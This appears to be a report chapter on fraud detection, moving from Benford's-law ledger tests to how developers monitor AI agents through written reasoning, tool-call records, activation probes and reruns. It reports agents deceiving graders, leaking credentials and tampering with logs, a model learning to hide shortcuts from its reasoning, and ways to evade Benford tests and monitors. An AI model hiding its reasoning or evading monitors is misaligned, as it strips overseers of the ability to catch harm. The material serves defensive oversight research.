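| Expected payments | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Payments in the ledger | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

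An auditor can measure the mismatch by adding up, for all nine digits,

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The total is about 30, and the missing 1s contribute 11 of that. If the law applied and the payments were independent, a total above 15.5 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so this ledger deserves a closer look. A ledger of 20 payments with the same proportions would score only 6 and pass.

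The Benford's law test assumes that people who invent numbers don't know the law or can't imitate it. *Benford's Law and First Letter of Word* says the law can expose faked accounts because the people faking them don't know it, which is a plausible explanation but not a measured result. However, when the sociologist Andreas Diekmann asked people to fabricate statistical estimates for *Not the First Digit!* (2007), small first digits were more common than large ones, as the law predicts. The later digits fitted the law less well, so he suggested paying more attention to those.

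Language models may make different errors from people when they invent numbers, because they learn from text full of real ones. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that digits in a large collection of training text were skewed toward small values, as Benford's law predicts. When models made numerical mistakes, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly. If the same bias affects invented payments, a model's ledger might pass the Benford test or contain too many 1s, whereas the bookkeeper's contained too few. But inventing a payment is different from making a calculation mistake, and the first wrong digit may not be the first digit of the number. A direct comparison would involve having people and models invent a ledger for the same company.

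An agent that expects a Benford's law test can generate payment amounts with a line of code instead of making them up. If the code picks u uniformly at random between 1 and 4 and sets the amount to 10ᵘ dollars, the payments will range from $10 to $10,000 and follow the law apart from chance variation. Checking each payment against the bank statement and the supplier's own records would be much harder to defeat.

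A ledger can fail a Benford's law test on first digits without containing any fraud. The law doesn't apply to numbers that people assign, such as invoice or telephone numbers, and it works badly when amounts cover a narrow range. Monthly rents between $700 and $900, for example, can't begin with 1. Fixed prices and spending limits have a similar effect. If customers let their agents spend up to $100 and the agents often choose something just below the limit, far more payments will begin with 8 or 9 than the law predicts, even if none are fraudulent.

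Benford's law is still useful only as a quick first check for carelessly invented numbers, and it doesn't help against an agent that prepares for it. Automated typing and mouse movement stop being useful signs of fraud wherever many honest customers use agents, and could eventually become signs of an honest customer. Velocity rules need new thresholds and should count activity per paying account. Links through payout accounts and delivery addresses remain the most useful signal, as long as the fraud needs somewhere to send the money or goods.

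## Evidence that only an AI agent leaves

A bank can see what a customer's agent buys. The agent's developer can also read what the agent wrote before it bought anything, and can restart it from the same point to see whether it makes the same choice, neither of which an employer can do with an employee.

A developer has four kinds of evidence about its own agents that don't exist for people, or exist only in fragments. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an action. The tool-call record contains every command the agent issued and everything it got back. Activations are the numbers the model's network computes as it processes text. Because a model is a file, the developer can also copy it and rerun the same situation many times.

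### Alerts from written reasoning

A reasoning monitor is usually another language model. It receives the agent's transcript and a description of what to look for, such as deception or data theft, and returns a score that can trigger an alert. This can work because agents tend to plan long tasks in text, so a plan to misbehave often appears in the transcript before the agent carries it out.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors that read an agent's reasoning, using 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed one thing about a task, such as by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could detect from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In others, they directly measured misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task, and checked whether the monitor had predicted it. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the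 reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The monitors did badly on one task about sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to please the user.

One of the study's measures is G-mean², the share of bad cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases that it clears:

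G-mean² = P(alert | hostile) × P(no alert | honest)

A monitor that catches 90% of hostile sessions and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores 0. The measure is useful for comparing monitors, but it ignores the base rate. If 10 in a million sessions are hostile, as in the earlier example, the first monitor raises 9 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones.

### OpenAI's estimate for the July attack

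Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of its staff's coding agents. It had focused less on research workloads, which included the hacking test where the attack began. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test, in which the agents were unusually easy to read because they wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring software. An agent that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch.

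OpenAI does not report the number of sessions, alerts or false alarms for its internal coding agents. Those figures would be more useful than another test on the July runs. Most coding sessions are presumably honest, so the figures would show how often the monitor flags ordinary work.

The new targets allow 30 minutes to notify staff after the monitor finds something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, and everyone meets both targets, the run stops within an hour of the finding. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from one of its workers. Even if the monitor had detected the breach immediately, staff could therefore have been notified too late to keep those credentials private.

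Reasoning is also useful after a run has ended, because a developer can search old transcripts for behaviour that nobody was looking for during the run. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs this way. During one training run behind the main July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every unauthorised message equally would not have detected the change.

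### When training penalises the reasoning

A reasoning monitor depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

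During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

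Clean reasoning became much weaker evidence of honesty over training. If honest runs never mention a shortcut, clean reasoning had a likelihood ratio of 0.112 at the start, so it cut the odds that the model had taken a shortcut about ninefold. By the end, the ratio was 0.364, and clean reasoning cut the odds less than threefold. An open admission was still just as incriminating.

Google also looked at a comparable run after it stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, though two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a frontier model.

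Such accidents have also affected released models. OpenAI found that graders, the models that score an agent's work during training, were shown the agent's written reasoning in some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, and a similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

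OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with its analysis. But an average score could miss a change in something rare. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 15 episodes in a million

which is far too few to move the average, but perhaps enough over a very large training run to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research considers this kind of suppression unlikely and puts it at roughly 3%. OpenAI's check on the graders was also too coarse to rule out a small effect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree on 3% of episodes merely because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect from seeing it.

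The OpenAI study of 2025 is more reassuring about ordinary training, which rewards results without grading the reasoning. Monitorability stayed about the same over two large training runs and rose in the early steps. However, Redwood Research warns that training pressure on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, and that a new model may pick up habits from the outputs of older ones. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may therefore not be enough to keep it monitorable.

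Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. A developer should put less trust in reasoning that shows no signs of misbehavior if the model could easily have left them out, though the ability doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

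### Where an instruction came from

The tool-call record doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. An agent's record contains nearly everything that could have prompted an action, because the agent can use only information that is in its transcript or that the model learned in training. Employers' logs of staff computer use, by contrast, leave out the phone call or corridor conversation that prompted an action.

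This helps distinguish the two agents that copied the same folder to the same storage service, one to make a backup and the other on an attacker's instructions. Their actions are identical, but a monitor with the full record can check where the storage address first appeared. The first agent got it from the operator's request, and the second from a web page it had read ten minutes earlier. The monitor can raise an alert whenever an agent sends data to an address that came from outside material.

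That rule will cause false alarms, since an honest purchasing agent routinely takes suppliers' addresses from websites. It also won't catch a misaligned agent that already had access to a suitable destination. For those cases, the monitor has to judge whether the action fits the task.

OpenAI offers customers a form of this called auto-review. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and it can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Reviewing a call before it runs can prevent harm that an alert would only report, but it slows the agent down.

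Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents tried to tamper with logs, so operators need to keep all these records where the agent can't reach them.

### Lie detectors for models

The polygraph has to infer a lie from sweat and breathing. With a model, researchers can examine the computation that produced the statement. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's activations. In the simplest version, software averages the activations over the words of a reply to get a list of numbers h, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

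score = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from examples that researchers have labelled as honest or as lies, and a high score raises an alert.

Labelling examples of lies is difficult because a wrong answer may be a mistake. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on replies from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers by language models. A reply in its training data counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answers correctly. Examiners could rarely apply this test to a person, since they would need to know what the person says when not lying.

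A probe trained on one kind of lie may miss others, so *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* scores its probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. Coverage is limited. Of the four models in the study, only Llama has data for all three unfamiliar settings, and Gemma has data for just one.

Earlier probes also flagged honest text as deceptive. Researchers trained them in 2025 on pairs of instructions to detect the intention to lie, not just false statements. A follow-up study that year, discussed in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), found that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. They may have learned to detect non-factual text rather than lies.

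This makes it impossible to quote a single error rate for a probe. In an invented example, a probe catches 95% of familiar lies and flags 1% of ordinary office work but 30% of fiction. If fiction makes up 5% of an advertising agency's sessions, the overall false-positive rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2.5%

and the likelihood ratio falls from 95 to about 39. If the probe catches only 40% of an unfamiliar kind of lie, the ratio for that kind is about 16. An operator would have to measure both rates on its own agents' work.

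*Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to solve the problem with a more varied collection of falsehoods and more flexible probes, because models may represent different kinds of deception in different ways. It tests the probes on long transcripts of agents attempting sabotage and on models that lie about a hidden goal. It reports that the probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model never wrote down. Catching unwritten deception is the main reason to use probes, given what happened in Google's training run. But another group's probes failed in 2026 on a model with a hidden goal.

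Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text are also mixed. In some studies, probes were at least as good as text monitors at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe, and at detecting dishonest answers to dangerous requests. In another study, probes and similar tools gave no advantage to an AI agent auditing models for hidden problems.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some harmful actions, because an agent can cause harm without lying. For example, an agent that forwards customer files to an attacker may never make a false statement about it unless someone asks.

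### Running the same situation again

Suppose an agent that compares suppliers' prices emails a confidential price list to an outsider. Its developer can give a copy of the agent the same files, instructions and inputs the original had just before the email, and rerun it in isolation from the outside world. If an employee had sent the email, her employer could only ask her why she did it.

Suppose the list leaks in 8 of 10 reruns, but in none of 10 more after the developer removes one web page that the agent had read. If the page made no difference, the chance of all eight leaks falling in the runs with the page would be about 1 in 2,800. The page is therefore almost certainly the cause, and the developer can search for other agents that read it. If the leaks had continued without the page, the developer would next check the instructions or the model.

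Rerunning every session would be too slow and expensive, so reruns suit the second stage of triage, where they provide evidence that the first alert didn't use. A monitor could automatically rerun each flagged session a few times and page someone only if the agent repeats the harmful action.

Dismissing an alert because the agent doesn't repeat the action when rerun would be a mistake. Models choose their words partly at random, and an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The rerun also has to simulate every website and colleague the agent dealt with, and if the simulation is poor, the agent may recognise a test and behave differently.

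Questioning the agent afterwards is an alternative that takes fewer resources. In a 2025 study, OpenAI appended a question to the agent's task, reasoning and answer, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The follow-ups helped the monitor, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time, and repeating the question helped further. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning. Monitors that saw only the new answers gained less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than they admitted in their answers.

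A developer can put each question to a new copy of an AI agent that has not seen the earlier questions, whereas an employee who is interviewed repeatedly remembers them and can prepare.

### Monitors with the agent's blind spots

Most of these alerts come from a language model reading another model's work, and the two may be copies of each other. A copy is a poor monitor, just as it is a poor second approver of payments, because whatever misled the agent, such as a web page in the transcript, may also mislead the monitor. Wijk and colleagues saw a related problem when the model they used to review the July transcripts kept adopting the viewpoint of the agents in them.

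Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful runs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 17%, so the second reviewer adds very little. Two people with different backgrounds, such as a network engineer and an accountant, have learned from different cases and are less likely to overlook the same thing.

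Using a different model as the monitor should make its misses less correlated with the first reviewer's, but OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors, and the most capable one available may be the model that needs monitoring. A weaker monitor can still be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 20% of harmful runs and the weaker monitor independently misses 30%, together they miss only 6%. Models from different companies may still share training data, so operators have to test the two monitors together to see how often they miss the same runs.

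AI control researchers plan for the possibility that a model, even the one acting as the monitor, is working against its overseers.

People can't read millions of transcripts, but they can read a random sample of those the monitor cleared. If they find nothing wrong in 300, the monitor probably missed misbehaviour in fewer than 1% of the transcripts it cleared. This estimate only covers misbehaviour the readers can recognise, so it helps to choose readers with different training.

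### When the agent belongs to someone else

Most organisations that have to detect a hostile agent did not develop it. The table gives a judgement of what each party can normally see.

| Evidence | Developer | Customer using the model through its provider | Victim of someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | All of it | All of it for some models only | None |
| Tool calls | All | Those that pass through the customer's own software | Only requests that reach its systems |
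| Activations | All | None | None |
| Reruns | From the exact starting point | Approximate, while the provider still offers that version | None, apart from attacks on a copy of its own systems |

OpenAI's 2025 study could compare OpenAI's models only with outside models that show their full reasoning. It used three, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. A company or an attacker running an open-weight model on their own machines has the same access as a developer, except to the training records.

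Hugging Face was in the position described in the last column of the table in July. It had to work out what the agents were doing from commands and partly encoded traffic, while OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents explained their plans. A victim can send the developer an address and a time and ask which agent was there, but only after noticing the attack and guessing which developer's agent it was.

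An agent's written reasoning could give its developer a better warning than anything available for staff, as long as the developer measures the false-alarm rate on honest work and checks it again after every round of training. Probes are not ready to replace it. An organisation defending against other people's agents still has to rely on the traces those agents leave in its systems.
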